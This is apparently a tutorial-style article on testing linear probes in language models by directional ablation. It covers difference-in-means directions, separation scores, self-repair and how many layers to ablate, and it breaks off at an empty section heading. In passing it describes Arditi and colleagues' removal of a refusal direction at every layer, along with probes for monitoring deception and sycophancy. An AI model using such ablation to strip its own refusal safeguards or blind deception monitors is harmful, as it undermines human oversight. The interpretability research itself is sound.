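# Testing linear probes by ablation in language models: how many layers to ablate, and why ablating near the output can mislead

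## Background: probes, the residual stream and directional ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes between input and output. If a probe can tell sentences with positive sentiment from those with negative sentiment, the activations carry information about sentiment that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers use probes to study how language models represent concepts, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the growing use of probes to monitor models for toxicity, truthfulness or deception.

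Even when a probe works, the model may not use the information the probe detects. To test whether it does, researchers usually turn to directional ablation. They remove the one direction the probe relies on from the activations, let the model finish its computation, and measure what changes. This takes one line of code, but the result is harder to interpret because it depends on which direction is removed, how many layers are ablated, how far those layers are from the output, and where the effect is measured.

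### The residual stream and the output

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector of d numbers; d is 512 in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

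Neither part replaces the vector. In the description that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, each part computes an update from the current vector and adds it:

h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, to which each layer adds an attention update and an MLP update. (Some models, including Pythia, compute both updates from the same input, but they still add them.) After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and every update. Whatever layer 5 adds is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it.

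To turn the last vector into a prediction, the model first applies a final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard scale. In layer normalization, the common version, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The model then computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the normalized vector with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, points out that one can fold the learned weights of the normalization into the matrix that follows, and so treat a prediction as a sum of contributions from all the layers. This is approximate, because the division depends on the whole vector and cannot be folded in.

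*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) defines the residual stream at a layer as the vector immediately after that layer, before any final normalization. But for models of the GPT-NeoX type, which include Pythia, the standard option for exporting hidden states returns a normalized vector as its last entry. A researcher who trains a probe on that entry and then ablates the vector before normalization is probing one vector and ablating another, and will get no error message.

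### Linear probes and the difference-in-means direction

A linear probe for a concept that is either present or absent computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. It predicts "present" when the result is positive. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed such classifiers as a general tool for studying neural networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, since training a probe doesn't change the network. In ResNet-50, an image model, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

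That improvement seems paradoxical because a later layer computes its output from an earlier one, so it cannot contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio concluded that the probes measured how conveniently the network had arranged the information, not how much there was. In language models too, "readable" information is information that a weighted sum can extract.

Many studies skip the training and use the difference-in-means direction. They collect activations for texts that express the concept and for texts that do not, average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one:

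u = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

Here m₊ is the average activation with the concept present, and m₋ is the average without it. Suppose activations had only three dimensions, with m₊ = (4, 5, 1) and m₋ = (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The probe's score is the dot product h·u. Since m₊ scores 6.4 and m₋ scores 1.4, a threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, makes a working classifier.

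### Why a readable concept may go unused

*Understanding intermediate layers* gives a reason to be cautious about probes. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network with random weights, using a set of handwritten digits. The random layers still reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The probes could therefore identify the digits accurately even though the network had learned nothing and could not have been using the digits' identity.

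*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists several ways in which high probe accuracy can mislead. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. Later layers may not use what the probe finds. A sufficiently flexible probe can even fit noise. The standard safeguard against fitting noise is the control task, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Researchers give each word type a random label and check whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it can, it may be memorizing words. But a probe can pass this test even when the model does not use the concept at all, because the test examines only the probe.

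More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this gap by splitting a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many components, few of them active at once. It ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones. So the probe had picked up some features that affected the model's answer, along with many that had little effect on it.

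A probe trained on one concept may find a direction that also partly represents another. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar and Prasad (2026) studied arithmetic in language models and could decode nearly every concept they tried, but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially.

### Deleting a direction

Directional ablation removes from an activation h its component along a unit vector u:

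h' = h − (h·u)u

With u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from above and the activation h = (5, 5, 2), the dot product h·u is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. This is above the threshold of 3.9, so the probe classifies the concept as present. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from h, which leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The new dot product with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third coordinate doesn't change because its axis is at right angles to u.

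After the operation, every activation scores zero on this probe, whatever the text was about. The two class averages also become identical, at (0.16, −0.12, 1), which is one reason to measure the effect at a later layer. Individual activations still differ in every direction perpendicular to u.

Researchers tested probes by deletion before the current popularity of single directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses the grammatical properties that probes find in it. They kept removing directions until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label, then checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

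A probe predicted fine-grained part of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Random deletions of the same size cut it only to 56.5%. A probe predicted the beginnings of phrases almost as well, with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance to the task. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the result for phrase beginnings shows that a probe can accurately predict a property whose removal doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

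Even in this example, the same property can look unused or slightly useful depending on the task. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as in its training, deleting information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were somewhat larger than those from random deletions.

Deleting a single direction takes less computation than this, and its use has spread. Arditi and colleagues (2024) removed one direction at every layer and found that, in 13 open chat models, it governed whether the model refused harmful requests. Jiang now describes the test as a default step in probing pipelines, in which researchers find the direction, delete it, and treat the change in task accuracy as evidence about whether the model depends on the concept.

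### Three questions for one operation

The formula for directional ablation is the same whatever a researcher wants to learn, so a researcher can easily answer one question and report having answered another. For example, a researcher might ablate a sentiment direction in a model that continues film reviews.

To test whether this direction carries the readable signal, we can delete it and measure how far apart the model's activations for positive and negative reviews still are at some later layer. If they have moved close together, the direction was a good summary of what a probe could read. This measurement evaluates the probe but doesn't show how much, if at all, the deletion changed the continuations that the model writes.

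Another test is whether the model's output is sensitive to the direction. We run the model to the end with and without the ablation and compare logits, task accuracy or generated text, for example the probability of "wonderful" against that of "dreadful" as the next word. A change shows that something downstream depended on the deleted component, but not that sentiment was the reason, because the component may also have carried enthusiasm, formality or anything else that varied with sentiment in the training examples.

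Whether the model needs the concept is a stronger question than either. To answer it, the researcher has to remove sentiment in every form the model could use, then measure whether task accuracy falls. Deleting one direction rarely removes every form. In every case that Jiang checked, a new probe trained on the ablated activations matched the old one's accuracy, so the concept was still available. A large drop in task accuracy then shows only that the model is sensitive to losing one direction, and a drop near zero does not show that the concept is unused.

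Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that even when ablation removes a concept completely, it can help determine whether a model uses the concept, but not how.

### Henry's corpus and the handoff layer

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) contains the most extensive measurements of how the position and number of ablated layers affect the result. The first version appeared in May 2026. The second, from August, covers more models and withdraws several of the original claims, so figures from the two versions cannot be combined.

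The second version covers 29 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma-2 and Phi families. They have 70 million to 14 billion parameters and 6 to 48 layers. Henry tested each model on 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation, sarcasm, certainty, deception and urgency, for a total of 493 concept-model pairs. Each concept has 250 contrastive pairs of passages, except exfiltration (the unauthorized transfer of data), which has 249 after Henry corrected a labelling error. The passages in a pair share a topic and style, and one expresses the concept while the other should not. Henry records the residual stream at the last token of each passage and computes a difference-in-means direction at every layer.

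Fourteen language models from five companies wrote the passages, and a pair entered the collection only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on the label. Human raters later confirmed most of the contrasts, but they found that for moral valence, causation and deception, many passages that should have lacked the concept expressed its opposite. For example, some described immoral conduct where the design called for morally neutral text. The directions for these three concepts therefore run from one pole to the other, so their names are slightly misleading.

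The ablation experiments on this corpus measure the signal in the residual stream. Henry measures how much of the separation between the two classes survives at the model's final layer, and had designed a large test of changes in output but not yet run it. The results therefore show how well a direction captures what is readable, but not whether the model depends on the concept.

Henry chooses where to ablate by tracking the separation score across layers. This score is the distance between the two class averages divided by the typical spread within the classes. It often has more than one peak. In a companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), Henry merges peaks separated by only a shallow dip, then divides the model's layers into regions at the low points between the remaining peaks. Every layer, from layer 0 to the final layer, belongs to exactly one region. A concept has 2.21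 regions per model on average.

The handoff layer of a region is the first layer after it, or the model's last layer if the region runs to the end. With N layers numbered from 0 to N − 1:

handoff layer = min(last layer of the region + 1, N − 1)

For the concept of temporal order in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, separation peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. If the low point between these peaks falls at layer 8, the first region covers layers 0 to 8 and has its handoff at layer 9. The second region then covers layers 9 to 23 and has its handoff at layer 23, the last layer. Henry takes the difference-in-means direction at the end of each region and deletes it at that region's handoff layer.

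The handoff layer is calculated from the region's boundary, although its name suggests an event detected in the model. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* also gave that impression by describing a threshold for how fast the concept's direction was still turning. According to the second version, the software never contained such a threshold. The calculation often places the handoff layer at the end of the network, because 493 of the 1,091 regions in the corpus run to the final layer, after which only the normalization and the unembedding remain.

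## Choosing the direction and the measurement

Before choosing which layers to ablate, a researcher has to decide how to compute the direction and what to measure after ablation. Henry's main experiments use the difference-in-means direction and the separation score at the final layer. Other reasonable choices can give different results on the same model, and for one combination the result follows from arithmetic alone.

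### Difference-in-means or a trained classifier

The main alternative to the difference-in-means direction is logistic regression, which adjusts a probe's weights until its scores predict the labels as well as possible. Henry compared the two methods in 102 cells, one for each combination of 17 concepts and six models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. Within a cell, both methods used the same layer and the same 400 training passages, and Henry scored them on 100 held-out passages. The passages came in pairs of near-copies. Henry kept each pair on the same side of the split, because a classifier trained on one passage could otherwise have scored well on the other by recognizing it.

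Henry scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. Logistic regression averaged 0.998 and difference-in-means 0.965, but the median gap was only 0.008, because the two methods detect most concepts about equally well and differ a lot on only a few. In the 54 cells where difference-in-means already reached 0.99, logistic regression added 0.002. In the 22 cells where difference-in-means fell below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119.

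The weak cells were mostly those for deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. On the last three, logistic regression did about as well as it did on other concepts, or better, so a good linear readout existed and difference-in-means did not find it. Deception was hard for both methods (0.976 for logistic regression, 0.880 for difference-in-means). Logistic regression scored a perfect 1 in 67% of all cells but never on deception. Henry suspects that some of the deception pairs have poor labels.

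A third method uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the two activations in each matched pair and takes the leading direction of these differences, whereas difference-in-means takes their average. Henry found the two methods almost equivalent overall. Difference-in-means was ahead by 0.007 AUROC at the handoff layers, and it was ahead in all six models. The exceptions were cells where the cosine between the two directions was below 0.90. There the principal component was worse by 0.139 on average, because the variation among the differences was larger than what they had in common. The gap was about the same with 10 training pairs as with 200.

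### Checking that the direction is stable

Any direction computed from a limited number of examples contains some noise, and the split-half check estimates how much. We divide the pairs into two halves, compute the difference-in-means direction from each half at the same layer, and take the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means they are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

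Henry ran this check on seven models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5, Llama and Phi families and found cosines between 0.966 and 0.975, with a mean of 0.970. For gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the cosine was 0.760. A classifier trained on one half of Gemma's pairs still separated the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999, so the concepts were present in its activations. But the differences between paired passages were spread over many more directions in Gemma than in the other models. The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variation, was 20 to 78 in Gemma and 3 to 14 in the others. When the differences vary in so many directions, it takes more pairs to estimate their average reliably.

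How many more pairs depends on how fast the noise shrinks. If each estimate is the true difference plus independent noise, and the squared length of the noise falls in proportion to the number of pairs n, then two estimates agree with a cosine of about

cos(n) = 1 / (1 + c/n)

where c is larger for noisier concepts. Henry fitted this curve and obtained a median c of about 49 for gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2, so Gemma needs roughly 15 times as many pairs for equal stability. Solving for a cosine of 0.95 gives n = 19c, which is about 930 pairs for a typical concept in Gemma and 63 in GPT-2. For the slowest concepts, such as deception and agency, the estimate is 1,272 to 1,486 pairs. The corpus has 250. These budgets are extrapolations from the curve, and a separate pilot put c at about 81, which would raise the typical requirement in Gemma to about 1,500.

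The choice of layer was less stable than the direction. When Henry selected the handoff layer separately from each half, the selections agreed for only 3 of 16 concepts in gemma-2-2b, and for between 6 and 14 of 17 in the other models. Henry recommends running the split-half check before applying the method to a new model. A low cosine is a reason to collect more pairs, not to conclude that the model represents the concept weakly. Ablation results are hard to interpret when the direction has a low cosine, because much of what the ablation removes may be noise.

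### Directions that carry almost no variance

A trained classifier can also go wrong because researchers often standardize activations before training the probe. They subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation σ, so that all coordinates vary on the same scale. To ablate the probe's direction in the model, they then have to convert the weights back by dividing each one by its coordinate's σ. Jiang points out that this conversion magnifies the weights on coordinates that barely vary.

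Suppose a probe trained on standardized activations gives a weight of 1 to a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and a weight of 0.1 to another with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first coordinate dominates on the standardized scale. Converting the probe to the original scale divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. The weights become 0.1 and 10, so the unit direction is about (0.01, 1.00), almost entirely along the second coordinate. If the two coordinates vary independently, activations have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 along this direction, compared with about 7 along a typical random direction. The converted probe classifies exactly as before, but ablating its direction hardly changes the activations.

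Jiang encountered this problem in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. The task was Parity, in which the model reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Jiang detected the problem by comparing how much the activations varied along the probe's direction with how much they varied along random directions at the same layer. In most cells, the variation was tens of times as large along the probe's direction. In pretrained Mamba on Parity, the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Ablating the direction there reduced accuracy by 0.02%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that Mamba didn't use the parity information. Jiang treats single-direction ablation as uninterpretable in any cell with a ratio below 3. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, but the ratio takes little computation and can be reported with every result.

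The mismatch between probed and ablated vectors described earlier for GPT-NeoX models can also occur in Mamba, in a different form. A Mamba block returns its update and the previous residual stream separately. If a researcher stores only the previous residual stream, the probed vector comes from one block before the ablated one. Jiang measured a relative difference between the two vectors of 0.31 in the middle of the network and more than 0.90 at either end.

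### When a good detector is the wrong direction to ablate

Even a stable direction along which activations vary a lot may be the wrong one to ablate, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that most affects the model's behaviour.

Suppose that the sycophantic answers in a dataset, those that agree with users or flatter them regardless of the facts, are also more formal than the others. Suppose too that the first coordinate of the activation makes the model sycophantic and the second represents formality. If the class averages differ by 1 on the first coordinate and by 3 on the second, the difference-in-means direction is about (0.32, 0.95), which is mostly formality. Two new prompts that differ by 1 on the first coordinate and are equally formal will still differ by 0.9 on that coordinate after ablation. Removing the direction therefore leaves the behaviour nearly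 intact, even though the direction detects sycophancy in the dataset very well.

One can look for such a confound by finding the direction of greatest variation within the classes, removing it from the activations and recomputing the difference-in-means direction. A low cosine between the old and new directions means the old one pointed largely along variation that also exists within each class. The check will miss a confound that varies little within the classes.

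Logistic regression can also fail, for a different reason. Suppose the first coordinate contains a sycophancy signal s plus unrelated variation n, and the second contains only n. The best classifier uses the direction (1, −1)/√2, subtracting the second coordinate from the first to cancel n and recover s exactly. Ablating that direction turns the activation (s + n, n) into (n + s/2, n + s/2), which leaves half of the signal in the first coordinate and adds half to the second. The class averages differ only on the first coordinate, so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0). This direction detects s less accurately because n is mixed in, but ablating it leaves (0, n), which contains no signal.

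Llama-3 shows this split between detection and ablation. At layer 12, difference-in-means and logistic regression both produced directions that detected sycophancy on held-out data with an AUROC of at least 0.91. Steering by subtracting larger multiples of either direction made sycophantic answers steadily rarer. Ablating the difference-in-means direction also reduced sycophancy, but ablating the logistic-regression direction had no detectable effect. The confound check gave a cosine of 1.00, so there was no sign that the difference-in-means direction had picked up within-class variation. The second example above would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't show that it was the cause.

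Steering and ablation can disagree because a large enough push along a direction can change the output even if the model's activations normally vary little along it. Some researchers therefore add ablation as a second check, but the concept may remain available elsewhere after ablation, as Jiang showed with refitted probes.

### What to measure after the ablation

The common measurements differ in how close they are to the model's behaviour.

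| Measurement | What a drop or change supports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Separation score at a later layer | The direction carried much of the difference between the class averages | Provides no evidence about the output |
| Probe accuracy at a later layer | The ablation disrupted what that probe reads | A newly trained probe may still succeed |
| Task accuracy | The model's answers are sensitive to the direction | Misses changes too small to alter an answer |
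| Logit difference | The output scores are sensitive to the direction | A large change may leave the answer the same |
| Generated text | The ablation changes what the model writes | Needs a reliable way to score the text, and early changes affect everything after them |

Besides the drawback in the table, probe accuracy has the practical problem that it often reaches its maximum. If a probe scores 100% at six layers, the "best" layer is whichever one the software lists first. Jiang found that the drop measured after ablation then depends on how the software breaks the tie. The separation score has no such maximum, so it is more useful for comparing layers.

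Task accuracy and logit difference both measure the output, but they can rank the same ablations differently. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models small binary trees and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. They trained probes to read a node's depth and its distance from other nodes, then combined the probes' directions into a six-dimensional subspace. They ablated this subspace at layer 31 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason step by step.

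In one experiment, Dawes and colleagues let the model write a new answer and scored its accuracy. In another, they fed the model its original answer token by token (teacher forcing) and recorded how far the logits moved. Removing the entire activation at the ablated layer hurt accuracy most, reducing it to zero, but moved the logits less than removing the six probe dimensions did. Removing the six leading principal components of the activations recorded during the model's reasoning reduced accuracy about as much as removing the probe dimensions, but it also moved the logits less. Which ablation appears to matter most therefore depends on the measurement.

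The two procedures also expose the model to different text. In free generation, an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later token, so a small change can grow into a wrong answer. Teacher forcing prevents this by keeping the earlier tokens fixed. It therefore isolates the immediate effect of the ablation at each position, while free generation shows the accumulated effect that a user would see.

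A drop in task accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison, because removing any directions may do some damage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the probe subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 percentage points, while removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 2.75. In a chat model of similar size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. The chat model gives much stronger evidence that the probe subspace matters, since in the reasoning model removing a random subspace caused about half as large a drop as removing the probe subspace.

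These GSM8K figures cover only problems that the model had originally solved, so accuracy could only fall. On HiBench, a collection of tasks about hierarchies, one task was to find the common ancestor of two nodes. The model kept 51.52% of its correct answers on this task after the probe ablation and 72.73% after a random one. But the probe ablation also corrected some answers that had been wrong, so scoring only the originally correct ones would have overstated the drop in accuracy.

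Henry's evidence that concept directions affect a model's output comes from a small pilot in *The Concept Allocation Zone*. Henry reports that ablating a direction at a single layer changed the model's next-token predictions, and that the effect was specific to that direction in 27 of 28 models. However, ablating at the layer where separation peaked had no more effect than ablating at matched control layers. The pilot supports using these directions in behavioural experiments, but gives no support for using the separation score to choose the layer, which is the score's main purpose in Henry's method.

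### How ablation changes the separation score

Henry's separation score at a layer is

S = ‖m₊ − m₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

As before, m₊ and m₋ are the class averages, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the concept. The trace, tr, sums the variances of all coordinates, so the denominator measures how widely activations scatter around their own class average in all directions.

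The effect of ablation on this score, at the point where the ablation happens, follows from the definition in a few steps and doesn't depend on any of Henry's experiments. Let u be the ablated direction, and define two fractions:

- a is the share of the squared distance between the class averages that lies along u.
- b is the share of the total within-class variance that lies along u.

Ablation removes the part of the difference between the averages that lies along u, so the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − a. It also removes all variation along u, which multiplies the within-class variance by 1 − b. The score is the square root of the first quantity divided by the second, so the new score S' satisfies

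S'/S = √((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Multiplying this by 100 gives the retained percentage, which falls slowly at first because of the square root. If b is close to zero, ablating a direction that accounts for half of the squared distance leaves 71% of the separation, and ablating one that accounts for three quarters leaves 50%.

Suppose first that u is the layer's own difference-in-means direction. The whole difference between the averages lies along u, so a = 1 and the retained percentage is zero. This would happen with any two groups of text whose averages differ, even groups chosen at random. If a researcher computes the direction, ablates it and measures separation at the same layer on the same passages, the apparently perfect suppression provides no information about the model. Henry acknowledges this problem and treats only the effect that reaches the final layer as informative.

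Measuring on fresh passages removes the guaranteed zero, but the result depends on how stable the direction is. If we compute the direction from one half of the pairs and measure separation on the other half, a is the square of the split-half cosine. With b close to zero, a cosine of 0.970 gives a retained percentage of about 24%, and Gemma's 0.760 gives about 65%. Noise in the direction is enough to explain why the second ablation looks much weaker.

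Now suppose that u has little to do with the concept but carries much of the scatter within each class, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.40. Then

S'/S = √(0.95/0.60) ≈ 1.26

The retained percentage is 126%, even though the class averages moved slightly closer together, because the ablation removed 40% of the variance in the denominator. The score rises whenever b is larger than a, which can make it look as if the ablation strengthened the concept. This could realistically happen in language models, where a few coordinates with very large values often account for much of the total variance.

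Ablating u cannot increase the best possible linear accuracy at the point of ablation, whatever happens to the score. Any linear classifier that works on the ablated activations can be rewritten to work equally well on the originals, by removing the component along u from its weights. Henry also notes that two layers with the same score can differ in how well a classifier could separate the classes, because the score's denominator counts scatter in every direction, not just along the line between the class averages.

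The formula is not exact at later layers, because the model has transformed both the averages and the scatter by then. A score above 100% can still arise there in the same way. Henry found such scores in two GPT-2 models but did not establish the cause. To tell a stronger concept from reduced scatter, a researcher can report the within-class variance and the distance between the averages separately, before and after ablation.

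## How many layers to ablate

After choosing a direction and a measurement, a researcher has to decide which layers to ablate. Ablating a single layer may not be enough, because later layers can partly restore what was removed. Ablating more layers leaves fewer that can restore it, but the concept's direction may differ from layer to layer, so the researcher also has to decide which direction to delete at each one.

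### The main options

| Ablation | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Whether later computation depends on the direction at that point | Later layers may restore what the ablation removed |
| A few consecutive layers | Whether the effect grows when the next layers can't restore the signal at once | The last ablation is closer to the output, which can increase the effect by itself |
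| One layer per region | Whether the concept's directions at several depths carry more of the signal together than any one of them | An early ablation can change which direction matters later |
| Every layer, one fixed direction | Whether the model needs that particular direction anywhere | Misses the concept wherever it lies along another direction |
| Every layer, a new direction each time | Whether the model can do without the readable concept at any depth | Causes the most unrelated damage and doesn't show where the concept matters |

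A single-layer ablation is the easiest to interpret, because every later change follows from one deletion at a known place. At the opposite extreme, Arditi and colleagues studied refusal by deleting one fixed direction at every layer, so that no layer could pass anything to a later one along that direction. Researchers can make this change permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model writes along the direction.

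Henry's main experiments fall in between, with one ablation site per region and an ablation width of one at each.

### Self-repair

Ablating one layer may understate how much a component matters, mainly because later layers partly restore what the ablation removed, an effect called self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they calculated the direct effect, or how much the layer's own update adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced that update with one recorded on a different prompt and measured how far the logit fell.

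When McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer, the answer's logit usually fell by less than the layer's direct effect, which is how far it would fall if no later layer responded. One would expect a larger fall if later layers depended on the ablated layer's update. After attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain these responses, as an earlier hypothesis had proposed.

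Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text and in smaller components. They ablated individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a constant.

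Part of self-repair can happen without any later layer. Ablating a head often shortens the residual vector, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this may account for 30% of self-repair. Directional ablation always shortens the vector at the ablated layer, because it removes one component and adds nothing. For example, the vector (5, 5, 2) from the background section shrinks from a length of 7.3 to 2.2.

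### Recent explanations of self-repair

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a single explanation for self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda doubted there was one. In this account, some later components already counteract a signal in the intact model. When ablation weakens the signal, these components counteract it less, and the change looks like a repair.

Ahmad and colleagues studied self-repair in four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers shifted these neurons in steps toward their values on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the size of the shift, and of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced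 it. That ratio isn't typical of the whole model, because the researchers had selected components linked to words such as "true" and "lie". The evidence also comes from one task, measured at one token, so it doesn't establish how self-repair works when a model writes longer text.

On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, +1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. The scale also shows that setting something to zero may not be a neutral deletion. In the background section's example, the class averages scored 6.4 and 1.4, each 2.5 away from the midpoint of 3.9. Directional ablation sets every score to 0, which for a text with the concept is (0 − 3.9)/2.5 = −1.56. The ablation has pushed the text past the average of texts *without* the concept. If later layers respond in proportion, they will respond more strongly than to a neutral removal. To set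 the score to the midpoint instead, one can use

h' = h − (h·u − 3.9)u

The layer immediately after an ablation may respond most directly. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's update tended to point partly against the previous one, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. When they removed a layer's update entirely, the next layer's update shifted to point partly in the same direction as the removed one, replacing some of what was missing. This effect was strongest in early layers.

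Patrawala and colleagues also approximated a layer's response as linear. Along some directions, a small change x in the layer's input changes its update by rx, so the total change after the layer is (1 + r)x. In Llama 3.1 8B, the values of r for the strongest directions in the previous layer's update clustered around −1 and 0.5. If an ablation removes 10 units along one of these directions, the next layer adds all 10 back when r = −1 and removes another 5 when r = 0.5. How well a single ablation lasts may therefore depend on the direction as much as on the layer.

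The response also seems to depend on what the researcher removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that, in a vision model, compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not only on the size of the disturbance.

All of these experiments ablated layers, heads, neurons or blocks. Directional ablation of the residual stream instead removes everything that earlier layers have written along the ablated direction. Later layers could restore more or less than in these experiments, so a researcher has to measure how much they restore for each probe.

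### A toy model of ablation width

A toy model shows how self-repair affects comparisons between widths. Assume that an ablation removes the whole signal at a layer and that each later layer restores 10% of whatever is still missing. If k layers remain after the last ablation, the share still missing at the output is

suppression = 0.9ᵏ

In a model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, this gives:

| Ablated layers | Layers left after the last ablation | Suppression at the output |
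|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 | 28% |
| 19, 20 and 21 | 10 | 35% |
| 21 | 10 | 35% |
| 28 | 3 | 73% |
| 31 | 0 | 100% |

Widening the ablation from layer 19 to layers 19–21 raises suppression from 28% to 35%, but ablating layer 21 alone also gives 35%. The ablations at layers 19 and 20 added nothing, because ablating layer 21 removed whatever had returned by then. The wider ablation had more effect only because it ended two layers later, so the increase is not evidence that the concept was spread over three layers.

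A fair comparison of widths therefore holds the last ablated layer fixed, in this case by comparing layers 19–21 with layer 21 alone. If the wider ablation still has a larger effect in a real model, the earlier ablations have removed something that the last one missed. For instance, layer 20 might read sentiment from the ablated direction and write it along another, which ablating layer 21 doesn't remove. Henry's depth-matched control, described in a later section, shows how much of an apparent advantage can disappear when both sides of the comparison ablate the same number of layers at similar depths.

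The 10% rate is arbitrary, but over 12 layers it restores 72%, close to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured at middle layers. Restoration in real models is less even. In the Chinchilla model, much of the attention layers' response came from a single later layer, and Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest that the next layer can restore one direction completely while suppressing another further. The toy model also treats the last residual vector as the output and ignores the final normalization.

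Windows of layers raise a similar problem in activation patching, where researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied factual recall by copying MLP activations from a run with an intact prompt into a run with a corrupted one and measuring how much this restored the correct answer. Patching a window of adjacent layers produced a stronger peak than the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. A window can therefore reveal joint effects that no single layer has, but it can also make the information look more concentrated than the single-layer results suggest. Reporting both helps show how much of the peak comes from patching several layers together.

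### When the direction changes between layers

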